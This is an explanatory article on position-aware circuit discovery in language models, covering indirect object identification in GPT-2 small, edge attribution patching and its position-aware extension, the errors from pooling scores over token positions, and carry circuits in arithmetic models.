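# Position-aware circuit discovery: finding which model components matter at which tokens

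## Circuits, token positions and how information moves between them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by taking its computation apart. In language models, they often look for circuits. A circuit is the small part of a model's computation that produces one particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers at first traced circuits by hand, and since 2023 they have also had automatic methods that search the whole model. Most of these methods determine once for the whole prompt whether a component belongs to the circuit. Position-aware circuit discovery determines this separately at each token position and also traces the connections that carry information between positions.

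### The task

The natural next word in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, performs it. A short rule solves the task: of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause.

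A language model outputs a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The usual measure of success on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and partly because earlier findings are available for comparison.

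### What happens at one position, and what crosses between positions

The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits the example into 14 tokens, including the comma. "Mary" is at position 2, the first "John" at position 4, the second "John" at position 10 and the final "to" at position 14.

At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the token's position in the prompt. Each layer then adds the outputs of its attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) and its one feed-forward layer, or MLP. An MLP computes its output from the residual stream at one position and adds it back at that same position. Information from position 2 can therefore affect an MLP's output at position 14 only if an attention head has already moved it there.

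An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at position t, it compares the query at t with the keys at t and at all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

weight(t, t′) = softmax over t′ ≤ t of [ query(t) · key(t′) / √d ]

output(t) = W × sum over t′ ≤ t of [ weight(t, t′) × value(t′) ]

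Here d is the number of entries in the key vector, softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, and W is a matrix that converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. When the weight on position t′ is large, researchers say the head at t "attends to" t′.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, and it only moves it forward. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at position 14, while "Mary" enters at position 2. So at least one head has to carry the name forward, and other heads may have to carry the information needed to choose it over "John".

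### The model as a graph

To search for a circuit, researchers represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the components, and each edge connects one component's output to another's input. Every component adds its output to a shared residual stream, so each one's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and the graph has an edge from every component to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Most of them, 31,320, run into attention heads, since a head's query, key and value each count as a separate input. Another 1,014 run into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

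In that count, one edge stands for the same connection at all 14 token positions. If the graph instead has a separate copy of each component at each position, it has two kinds of edge. A within-position edge joins two components at the same token position through that position's residual stream. A cross-position edge carries information from one token position to a later one inside an attention head.

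A circuit is a minimal subgraph that runs from the input to the output and reproduces the behaviour.

### Patching and ablation

To find out which edges matter, experimenters compare two prompts. The clean prompt is the original, and the counterfactual prompt has the same form but "Mary" is no longer the right answer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses the counterfactual prompt "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Patching means replacing an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run. To patch an edge, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but gives the receiving component the output that the sending component had on the counterfactual prompt. Every other component still receives the sending component's clean output. If the logit difference falls, the edge was carrying information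 that the answer depended on.

Ablation is the broader idea of replacing an internal value to remove its task information. The replacement can be a counterfactual value, an average over many prompts, or zeros. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, which remove the information about which name a head is passing on but keep the information that it is passing on a name. Zeros remove both. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, since someone who wants the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next needs zeros, while someone who takes that for granted needs averages.

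A circuit is faithful to the extent that the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

### Scoring every edge at once

Patching edges one at a time takes a run of the model for each edge, so more than 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with a linear approximation that the researcher Neel Nanda had proposed. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives an edge from a sender u to a receiver v the attribution score

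score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ is the sender's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ its output on the counterfactual prompt, M the output measure (here the logit difference), and ∇ᵥM the gradient of M at the receiver's input on the clean prompt. The gradient tells how much M changes for a small increase in each entry of that input. So the first factor is how far patching would move the input, and the second is how sensitive the answer is to such a move.

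Suppose the vectors had only two entries. The sender's output is (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the counterfactual one, so the difference is (−2, 1). Let the gradient at the receiver's input be (0.6, 0.2). The score is −2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = −1.0. EAP estimates that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.0, so the edge pushes the model towards "Mary". A positive score would mean that it pushes towards "John". (Hanna and colleagues take the gradient of a loss, where lower is better, so their signs are reversed.) Edges of both signs can belong to a circuit, and they are usually ranked by absolute value.

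The method needs fewer passes because a receiver's input is the sum of all incoming outputs, so a small change in any one output has the same effect as an equal change in the total. One gradient per receiving input is therefore enough to score every edge that enters it. Scoring the whole graph takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass for the gradients.

EAP scores are only rough estimates of true patching effects. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a task where a four-layer model completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the scores overstated the effects by a factor of about two. Even so, EAP recovered the known circuits better than the earlier automatic method on two of three tasks. EAP only needs to identify the most important edges, and the approximation is often good enough for that. Hanna and colleagues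 later improved it by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts (five in their experiments), which helps when the gradient at the clean prompt is near zero. In late 2026, *Beyond Patching* still describes EAP and its variants as using gradients in place of a forward pass per edge.

### From hand-built circuits to automatic search and back to positions

The hand-built IOI circuit included token positions from the start. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, finding at each step the heads that fed into those they had already found. They assigned each of the circuit's 26 attention heads to a position in the prompt, and named the positions by role rather than number because the prompts follow 15 different templates.

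| Role | Token in the example | Heads of the circuit that act there |
|---|---|---|
| IO (indirect object) | "Mary", position 2 | none |
| S1 (subject, first time) | "John", position 4 | none |
| S1+1 (the token after S1) | "went", position 5 | 2 previous-token heads |
| S2 (subject, second time) | "John", position 10 | 3 duplicate-token heads, 4 induction heads |
| END (last token) | "to", position 14 | 4 S-inhibition heads, 3 name movers, 2 negative name movers, 8 backup name movers |

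The duplicate-token heads act at S2 and attend to S1, adding a signal at S2 that this token has occurred before. The induction heads add a similar signal indirectly, using S1+1, where the previous-token heads have stored which token came just before. The S-inhibition heads then act at END and attend to S2, moving the signal to END. There it changes the queries of the name movers, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary" (their average attention weight on the correct name is 0.59) and copy the name they attend to into the output. The negative name movers lower the correct name's logit, and the backup name movers mostly take over when the regular ones are knocked out.

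Much of the information that moves along this route is about position. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with S1 in a different position, which lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping it in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. This test was also position-specific, since, as Miller and colleagues point out, it ablated even the circuit's own heads at every position except the ones assigned to them.

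Building such a circuit takes a lot of skilled work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) set out to automate the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph and works back from the output towards the input. It patches each edge in turn and removes it if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. In one run on IOI, it returned nine heads, all in the hand-built circuit.

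For speed, ACDC's main experiments, and later EAP, made a single decision about each edge for all token positions. In the Python documentation task, researchers working by hand had found one head that did two different jobs at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that ACDC's output could not show this. Splitting the graph by position would have made the runs much slower on such long prompts. They did split it in a side experiment on pronouns, with prompts like "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", where they picked five tokens by hand and grouped the rest together. The busiest node in the resulting circuit was an MLP at the word "is", which would be hard to guess from reading the sentence.

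Haklay and colleagues brought positions back into automatic search in 2025. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge at each position and also scores cross-position edges, which EAP's formula does not cover. They argue that pooling over positions misses important edges and includes unimportant ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still makes one decision per edge for all positions and leaves position-aware discovery to future work.

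### One head at one position

Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) is one of the duplicate-token heads. It runs with the same weights at all 14 positions, but the hand-built circuit includes it only at S2.

At S2 the token is "John", and head 3.0 can attend to an earlier "John". In the counterfactual prompt that position holds "Sarah", a new name, so the head's output there is quite different. At S1 the first "John" has no earlier match in either prompt. At END the token is "to", which also occurs at position 6, so the head may well respond to the repetition. But the counterfactual prompt has "to" at the same two positions, so the head's output should hardly differ between the two runs, which makes the first factor in the EAP formula close to zero. Any response to the repetition at END therefore doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John".

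A position-specific circuit can represent this. It includes the within-position edge from head 3.0 to the value input of an S-inhibition head at S2 but not at the other 13 positions, and it includes the cross-position edge that carries this value from S2 to END. A position-pooled circuit has to either include the edge from head 3.0 at all 14 positions or exclude it at all of them.

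## When pooling over positions gives the wrong circuit

A position-pooled circuit needs a single score for each edge. EAP scores each edge separately at every token position, so on a 14-token prompt every edge has 14 scores, which researchers usually add up. Haklay and colleagues call this a common workaround, used because token positions are hard to account for, and they point out two errors it can cause. The invented scores below show both.

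| Edge | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 198 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Edge A has a strong effect at two positions, but the effects have opposite signs and add up to only 2. It therefore ranks below edge D, which has little effect at any position. This cancellation lowers recall, the share of important edges that make it into the circuit.

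Edge B has a modest effect at every position, and these effects sum to 150. This ranks it above edge C, which scores 100 at a single position. Such overestimation lowers precision, the share of the circuit's edges that are important.

Summing absolute values removes cancellation, so A now scores 198 and ranks first. It doesn't fix overestimation, and B still ranks ahead of C. Using only the largest absolute value puts C ahead of B, but B would get the same score even if it had 30 at one position and zero at the other four.

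The plain sum is a sensible quantity, since it is EAP's estimate of the effect of patching an edge at all positions at once. Patching A everywhere should change the output measure by about 2, so a pooled circuit without A may reproduce the model's answer quite well. It also may not, because 100 and −98 are both rough estimates and the true joint effect could be far from 2. Either way, anyone reading that circuit would miss A's two strong effects. With B and C, the problem is the number of edges. In a graph with separate positions, keeping B takes five edges with a score of 30 each, while keeping C takes one edge with a score of 100. A pooled circuit that includes C also includes four copies of it that do nothing.

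### How much the rankings change on IOI

To find out how often this happens in a real model, Haklay and colleagues ran EAP on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and ranked the edges by three rules. If s(e, x, t) is the score of edge e on prompt x at position t, the rules are:

signed: sum over x of | sum over t of s(e, x, t) |

absolute: sum over x of sum over t of | s(e, x, t) |

largest: sum over x of max over t of | s(e, x, t) |

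Scores from different positions can cancel under the signed rule but not under the absolute rule, so the difference between those two rankings measures cancellation. The absolute rule ranks an edge higher for having small effects at many positions and the largest rule doesn't, so the difference between the absolute and largest rankings measures overestimation. For each pair of rankings, Haklay and colleagues took the top 1%, 5% and 10% of edges from each and counted how many were in one list but not the other.

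Two rankings can also differ because of which prompts happen to be in the dataset. To control for this, the researchers applied the same rule to three subsets of the data and averaged the differences between the resulting lists.

| Error measured | Top share of edges | Edges that differ | Control | Rank correlation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
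| Cancellation | 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Cancellation | 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |
| Overestimation | 1% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 0.772 | 0.984 |
| Overestimation | 5% | 14.6% | 2.1% | 0.811 | 0.993 |
| Overestimation | 10% | 12.4% | 2.2% | 0.864 | 0.993 |

Cancellation changes roughly 56 of the about 325 edges in the top 1%, compared with 13 in the control. All the differences from the control are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The order of the edges also changes, most of all at the very top, where the edges of a small circuit would come from.

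This experiment shows that the rankings change, which is weaker than showing that the pooled circuit is worse. Some of the edges that drop out may have been close to the cutoff, and their replacements may work just as well. There is good evidence that circuits with quite different edges can do the same thing. The absolute ranking is also an imperfect standard, since it suffers from overestimation itself. Haklay and colleagues later compare circuits directly and report that position-specific ones preserve more of the model's behaviour at a given size.

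### Different edges, same behaviour

That evidence comes from Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied copying in Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, then a target word, then ten more random words, then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. In the counterfactual prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so there is nothing to copy.

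The researchers varied only how common the words were. They used four frequency bands, based on Pythia's training data and matched for word length, plus a control condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times on fresh prompts for every model and condition, which gave 75 pooled circuits.

The circuits for different bands had somewhat different edges. In all five models, Jaccard similarity (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) was higher for two circuits from the same band than for two from different bands, though only by 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger than those for common words. On their own, these results might suggest that the models have partly separate mechanisms for rare words.

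The circuits differed less in function than in their edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the common core, the edges shared by all five conditions, and added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band. The resulting accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuit. The researchers also patched the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The researchers call this mismatch between edges and function "phantom specialization".

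Circuits still had a small advantage on their own band, between 0.016 and 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros, and they attribute it to their usual ablation with counterfactual values. But zeros also pushed the larger models close to chance, which leaves little room for an advantage to appear.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs. In those six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In a smaller repetition of the Pythia study on subject-verb agreement, band-specific edges again helped other bands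 nearly as much as their own.

Repeated runs on a single band are the most useful comparison for the IOI rankings. In the 410-million-parameter model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.446. If the circuits in a pair are the same size, about 38% of the edges in each are missing from the other, more than twice the 17% that Haklay and colleagues found. Yet circuits worked about as well on another run's prompts as on their own. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because ACDC is less stable than a ranking by EAP scores, but a 17% difference in edges doesn't have to mean a difference in function.

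### Rescoring the edges by position

Pooling could have produced some of this agreement between bands. If rare and common words use the same edge at different positions, a pooled circuit works for both because it keeps the edge at every position, and the test doesn't reveal the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues list this among their limitations. To see how large the problem might be, they rescored the edges at each position using EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP by Hanna and colleagues.

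The last position, where the model predicts the target, had 64% to 74% of the total absolute score. Adding the signed scores over positions cancelled out 7% to 13% of that total. For edges that two circuits shared, the researchers then compared how each edge's score was distributed over the five repeated words, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two distributions have the same proportions. The similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same band and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different bands. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p was at most 0.0011 in every model), but it is equivalent to moving only one or two percent of an edge's score to another position.

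The cosine similarity between bands was 0.948 to 0.987 when the signed scores were summed over positions before the comparison, and 0.949 to 0.982 when positions were kept separate. In this task, pooling hid very little of the difference between rare and common words.

The paper draws only cautious conclusions from this. It rescored edges but did not rerun ACDC with separate positions, and for the three larger models the rescoring used different data from the original search. Scores that cancel between positions also affect the comparison between bands, so it doesn't separate how much of the difference comes from which edges a circuit uses and how much from where it uses them. Nor did the paper test whether a position-specific circuit for one band works on another. Another reason for caution is that, in the paper's results for the four larger models, circuits made of the top EAP-IG edges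 recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

The copying task is also an easy case for pooling. The clean and counterfactual prompts are identical before the repeated words, so every component has the same output in both runs at those positions, and every edge has a score of exactly zero. Most of the remaining score is at the last token, so pooling does little to mix scores from different positions. The target word is in the identical part of the prompts, so this pair can't show what happens at its position, even though the model has to use the word to copy it.

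### Carrying a digit

Adding numbers is a harder case. In 47 + 38, the ones add up to 15, so 1 carries over to the tens. In written addition, a carry always goes to the next column on the left. A model could work this way, with one token per digit and one attention head that moves the carry. With five columns, the head would connect four pairs of neighbouring columns. A pooled circuit can include the head, but it doesn't show which of the ten possible pairs of columns the head connects. It therefore leaves out the rule that carries go to the next column, which is most of what there is to explain.

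Real models do divide this work by position. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez studied a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. All the important calculations finished at 6 of the 18 token positions. Ablating all the attention heads at one of the later positions mainly spoiled one digit of the answer, and the affected digits followed the order the model predicts them. So the same few heads work on a different digit at each step. A pooled circuit for this model would probably include most of the heads, and a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

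In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) extended the work to models with two or three layers, most of which get fewer than 10 in a million questions wrong. For a five-digit model, they identified 48 of 152 combinations of component and position as useful and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, or 62% under a harsher ablation that used values from other prompts. When they preserved random sets of 48 combinations instead, the model kept none of its accuracy.

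These models don't copy the written method exactly. In 555 + 448, the ones produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only because they receive one from the ones, and the hundreds depend on the tens in the same way. Quirke and colleagues found that the models work out early whether each pair of digits produces a carry by itself, and resolve chains of carries like this one only later, when they are about to write the answer. The heads that resolve the chains may need information from several columns, so the model's connections may join columns that aren't adjacent. Finding out which columns they join requires experiments on a graph with separate positions.

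Even within one model, the position where a carry is computed can vary. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers with a space token between the digits. The model predicts each answer digit at the space just before it, and that space holds the incoming carry. For one middle column of their best model, patching that single position transferred the carry from another example in up to 84% of cases. For other columns, the model first assembles the carry at the neighbouring answer position, then moves it to the space before the digit.

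Separating token positions helps only if the digits are separate tokens. Llama-3-8B, one of the models Haklay and colleagues tested, splits a year such as 1741 into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. Any carry inside a three-digit token stays at one position, so a position-specific circuit can't separate its steps. The steps might still be separate at the level of neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models have largely independent groups of MLP neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds, and that other mechanisms probably handle the carries.

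### A check before choosing

Researchers can repeat the IOI comparison on their own task before deciding which kind of circuit to build.

1. Run EAP as usual, but keep the scores at each position separate. This takes no extra passes through the model. For a 14-token prompt in GPT-2 small, it gives about 455,000 numbers.
2. Rank the edges by the signed, absolute and largest rules. Each rule combines the positions within a prompt before adding up over prompts, so the prompts can have different lengths.
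3. Compare the top of the absolute ranking with the top of the other two, at about the size planned for the circuit.
4. Apply one rule to three subsets of the prompts and compare those rankings with each other. The subsets should be as large as the main dataset if possible, since smaller ones give noisier rankings and can hide a real effect of pooling.
5. If the rules differ more than the subsets do, build a circuit from each ranking and compare how faithful the circuits are on new prompts.

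If the rules differ no more than the subsets, pooling is reasonable. If they differ more but the circuits perform equally well, a pooled circuit is still good enough for listing the components that matter, but it is weaker evidence about any particular edge. To identify individual edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent extractions, or five for models with at least a billion parameters, and keeping only the edges that most extractions select. If the circuits perform differently, keeping the positions separate is better.

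Pooling also makes sense for a first shortlist of components, especially in ordinary text, where the tenth token of one prompt doesn't correspond to the tenth token of the next. It does little harm when nearly all of the score is at one position, provided that the counterfactual prompt changes every part of the input the researcher wants to study.

Like EAP itself, the check covers only within-position edges. In the addition example, all three rankings could agree perfectly without showing which column sends its carry to which. Finding that out requires scoring the cross-position edges too.

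## Building the graph and scoring edges between positions

A graph needs a separate copy of every component at each token position, and edges between the copies, to show which column sends its carry to which. Haklay and colleagues build such a graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the vectors that start each residual stream), the attention heads, the MLPs and the output logits, with one copy of each per position. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore become 2,016 nodes on the 14-token IOI prompt.

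Within a position, the edges are the same as in EAP, with separate ones for the query, key and value inputs of each head.

The edges between positions join two copies of the same head. A head at position t can attend to any position t′ up to and including t, and for each such pair the graph has three edges:

- The value edge represents the content that the head moves from t′ to t.
- The key edge represents the influence of t′ on how much attention it receives from t.
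- The query edge represents the influence of t on how much attention it gives to t′.

The query edge is the least intuitive because the model computes the query at t, with no input from t′. Its score measures how much the answer depends on comparing that query with the key at t′.

A route through the graph alternates between the two kinds of edge. The IOI route from head 3.0 follows a within-position edge at S2, then a value edge from S2 to END, then another within-position edge to the query input of a name mover. The name mover's query edges to "Mary" and "John" show how the signal shifts attention from one name to the other. Its value edge from "Mary" carries the name to the end of the prompt.

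Researchers who build circuits by hand usually find links between positions by looking for large attention weights. Haklay and colleagues object that this takes too much work in large models, leaves room for human bias, and may not identify the links that affect the answer. For example, a large weight on a position does not help distinguish "Mary" from "John" if the value there is the same in both prompts. They instead score each link in the expanded graph by its effect on the answer.

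### Counting the edges

The 32,491 edges at one position of GPT-2 small follow from the order of its layers. With the layers numbered from zero, a head in layer l can receive the output of the embedding and of 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in each earlier layer, so it has 1 + 13l senders. Each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, which gives 31,320 edges over the 12 layers. An MLP also receives the outputs of the 12 heads in its own layer, so it has 13(l + 1) senders, which gives 1,014 edges over all layers. The output receives from the embedding and all 156 components, which adds 157 edges.

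A prompt with T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 pairs of positions with t′ ≤ t, and each of the 144 heads has three edges for every pair. The whole graph therefore has

edges(T) = 32,491 × T + 3 × 144 × T(T + 1)/2

| Tokens | Edges within positions | Edges between copies of a head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 389,892 | 33,696 | 423,588 |
| 14 | 454,874 | 45,360 | 500,234 |
| 100 | 3,249,100 | 2,181,600 | 5,430,700 |
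| 1,000 | 32,491,000 | 216,216,000 | 248,707,000 |

The third column includes the pairs with t′ = t, since a head can also attend to its own position. For 12 tokens, 5,184 of the 33,696 edges stay within one position. The counts in the third column grow with the square of the prompt length and are larger than those in the second from 150 tokens on.

These counts agree with the averages that Haklay and colleagues report. In their Greater-Than task, the model has to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 41. GPT-2 splits this prompt into 12 tokens, so the formula gives 423,588 edges. The published figure is "423,59.0", which seems to be missing a digit but is otherwise within about ten edges of the formula's result. For IOI prompts with the correct name first, the published average is 593,474 edges, which corresponds to a little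 over 16 tokens.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and the same reasoning gives 1,592,881 edges at each position. The graph for a 16-token prompt then has about 25.9 million edges in total, close to the average of 25.7 million that Haklay and colleagues report for IOI. Their largest graphs have 33.8 million edges and are for Winobias, whose prompts have about 21 tokens. Winobias is a set of sentences that test whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to interpret a pronoun.

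Many of these edges can't have any effect in a given experiment. The counterfactual prompt for Greater-Than changes 1741 to 1701, which leaves the first seven tokens unchanged. As in the copying task, the within-position edges at those positions score exactly zero, and so do the key and value edges that start there. The query edges from later positions back to the first seven can still matter, because the later queries may change. At most 173,975 edges, or 41% of the graph, can therefore have a nonzero score.

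### Why EAP's formula stops at one position

EAP's formula relies on the receiver's input being a plain sum that includes the sender's output. This doesn't hold between positions, because the output of a component at t′ reaches the residual stream at t only through a head, which turns it into a key and a value. The value enters the sum at t after being multiplied by an attention weight and by the head's output matrix. The key affects only the attention weights, through a softmax that also depends on the keys at all other positions.

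Taking the gradient at the key itself doesn't solve the problem, because the same key affects the head's output at t′ and at every later position, and the gradient sums these effects. Suppose a head uses the key at the first "John" twice, once at the second "John" and once at the end of the prompt. The gradient combines the two uses into one quantity, but cross-position edges are meant to separate them.

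### PEAP's formulas for values, keys and queries

PEAP gets around this by treating the head's output at t as the place where the edge arrives. That output is a term in the residual stream at t, so it has a gradient that belongs to t alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the query, key and value of every head at every position.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the same vectors and the heads' outputs, and do a backward pass to get the gradient g(t) of the output measure at each head's output.
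3. For each head and each pair of positions, recalculate the head's output at t with one clean vector replaced by its counterfactual version.
4. Multiply the change in the output by the gradient:

score = (new output(t) − output(t)) · g(t)

The three kinds of edge differ only in what the researcher replaces in step 3. For the value edge, the researcher replaces the value at t′, and all attention weights stay the same. For the key edge, the researcher replaces the key at t′, which changes one comparison and, through the softmax, all the weights. For the query edge, Haklay and colleagues use the counterfactual query in the comparison with the key at t′ and the clean query in all the others.

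Some algebra makes it easier to see what the scores measure. Let a be the attention weight on t′ and W the head's output matrix. For the value edge, the change in the output is

a × W × (new value(t′) − value(t′))

So a value edge scores high when the head attends strongly to t′, the value there differs between the prompts, and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

For the key and query edges, suppose the replacement changes the comparison with t′ by δ. The weight on t′ then becomes

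new a = a × e^δ / (1 − a + a × e^δ)

The weights on the other positions all shrink or grow by the same factor, so that the total remains one. The head's output changes by

(new a − a) / (1 − a) × (W × value(t′) − output(t))

The last bracket compares the value at t′ with the mixture of values that the head already produces. When t′ gets more attention, the output moves towards the value at t′. If the two are equal, more attention to t′ makes no difference and the score is zero. If they differ, the edge can matter even when the value at t′ is zero.

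### A worked example

In a simple example, a head is at position 3 of a three-token prompt, and every vector has one entry. On the clean prompt, the query at position 3 is 1, the keys at the three positions are 2, 0 and 0, and the values are 1, 0 and 0. The gradient at the head's output is 2, and both d and W are 1.

The comparisons are 1 × 2, 1 × 0 and 1 × 0. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. Only the first value is nonzero, so the output is 0.787.

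| Replacement | New weights | New output | Change in output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1: from 1 to 0 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 0 | −0.787 | −1.57 |
| Key 1: from 2 to 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.454 | −0.91 |
| Key 2: from 0 to 2 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.468 | −0.319 | −0.64 |

The first replacement removes the content that the head was moving. The second leaves the content in place but removes the match that drew attention to it, so the head attends equally to all three positions. The third changes nothing at position 1 but makes position 2 match the query just as well, so position 1 gets less attention and less of its value gets through. The value at position 2 is zero before and after the replacement, so position 2 affects the output only by taking attention from other positions.

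A similar case could arise in IOI. A name mover head at END copies "Mary" because it attends to "Mary" more than to "John". If the key at "John" matched the query better, less of "Mary" would reach the output, even if nothing the head copied from "John" affected the answer.

Adding the scores doesn't give the joint effect. Replacing both value 1 and key 1 reduces the output to zero, a change of −1.57, but their separate scores sum to −2.48. The totals differ because once value 1 is replaced, the attention it gets no longer affects the output.

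Query edges have a related problem, because PEAP can give them nonzero scores even when replacing the query has no effect. In the example, replacing the query by 0 in the comparison with key 1 gives −0.91, the same as replacing that key by 0, since both make the product zero. The query edges to positions 2 and 3 score zero because their keys are zero. But suppose the keys were different and a new query raised all three comparisons by 1. The attention weights would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between comparisons. PEAP would still give the three edges scores of 0.24, −0.24 and −0.24, because it raises one comparison at a time.

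Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) avoid this in an appendix to *AtP* by connecting each query only to the head's output at the same position, while keys and values have an edge to every position they can affect. For a 12-token prompt in GPT-2 small, this reduces the number of edges inside heads from 33,696 to 24,192. The score of a query edge then corresponds to a replacement that could actually take place in the model, but it doesn't show which positions gain or lose attention when the query changes.

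### Keeping only the values

Some later work uses a shorter formula. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply PEAP to language models that grade text, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. They score an edge between positions as

m × weight(t, t′) × (value(t′) − counterfactual value(t′)) · gradient at the head's output

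Here m is either 1 or −1. The clean prompt deserves the higher rating in half of the prompt pairs and the lower rating in the other half. The sign of m aligns the scores from both halves so that they don't cancel when the researchers combine them.

Apart from the sign, this is PEAP's formula for value edges. In the worked example, it gives 0.787 × 1 × 2 = 1.57 for position 1. The number is positive because Feldhus and colleagues start from the counterfactual prompt and estimate the effect of restoring a clean value, where Haklay and colleagues start from the clean prompt and estimate the effect of removing one. (In a real model the two directions would also use different weights and gradients.)

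The formula gives zero for position 2 because the value there doesn't change, but PEAP gives −0.64 for the key edge from the same position. A graph with only value edges therefore shows what a head moves, but not how keys at different positions influenced where it attended. If the graph includes key inputs, some of the missing effect may appear in the within-position edges into the key at position 2, but those edges can't show which later position the key affected.

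Value edges capture most of the effect in tasks where the two prompts mainly change the content at a position the head attends to either way, but they can miss the cause when the prompts change where the head attends. The IOI circuit involves both content and attention, since the name movers copy a name and the S-inhibition heads influence which name they copy. A value-only graph can include the edge from "Mary" to END, but it has no edge for the drop in attention to "Mary" when "John" becomes a better match.

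The shorter formula needs no new softmax and gives each head one edge per pair of positions instead of three. Even so, Feldhus and colleagues had about 1.46 million candidate edges for a single task in Google's Gemma-3-12B, and they limited each task to between 100 and 500 prompt pairs to keep the computation manageable.

### What the scores cost

PEAP needs only the same three passes through the model as EAP and the original method in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*. The rest of the work is multiplying vectors. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so scoring all 454,874 within-position edges of a 14-token prompt takes about 350 million multiplications, less than a third of the number in a single forward pass.

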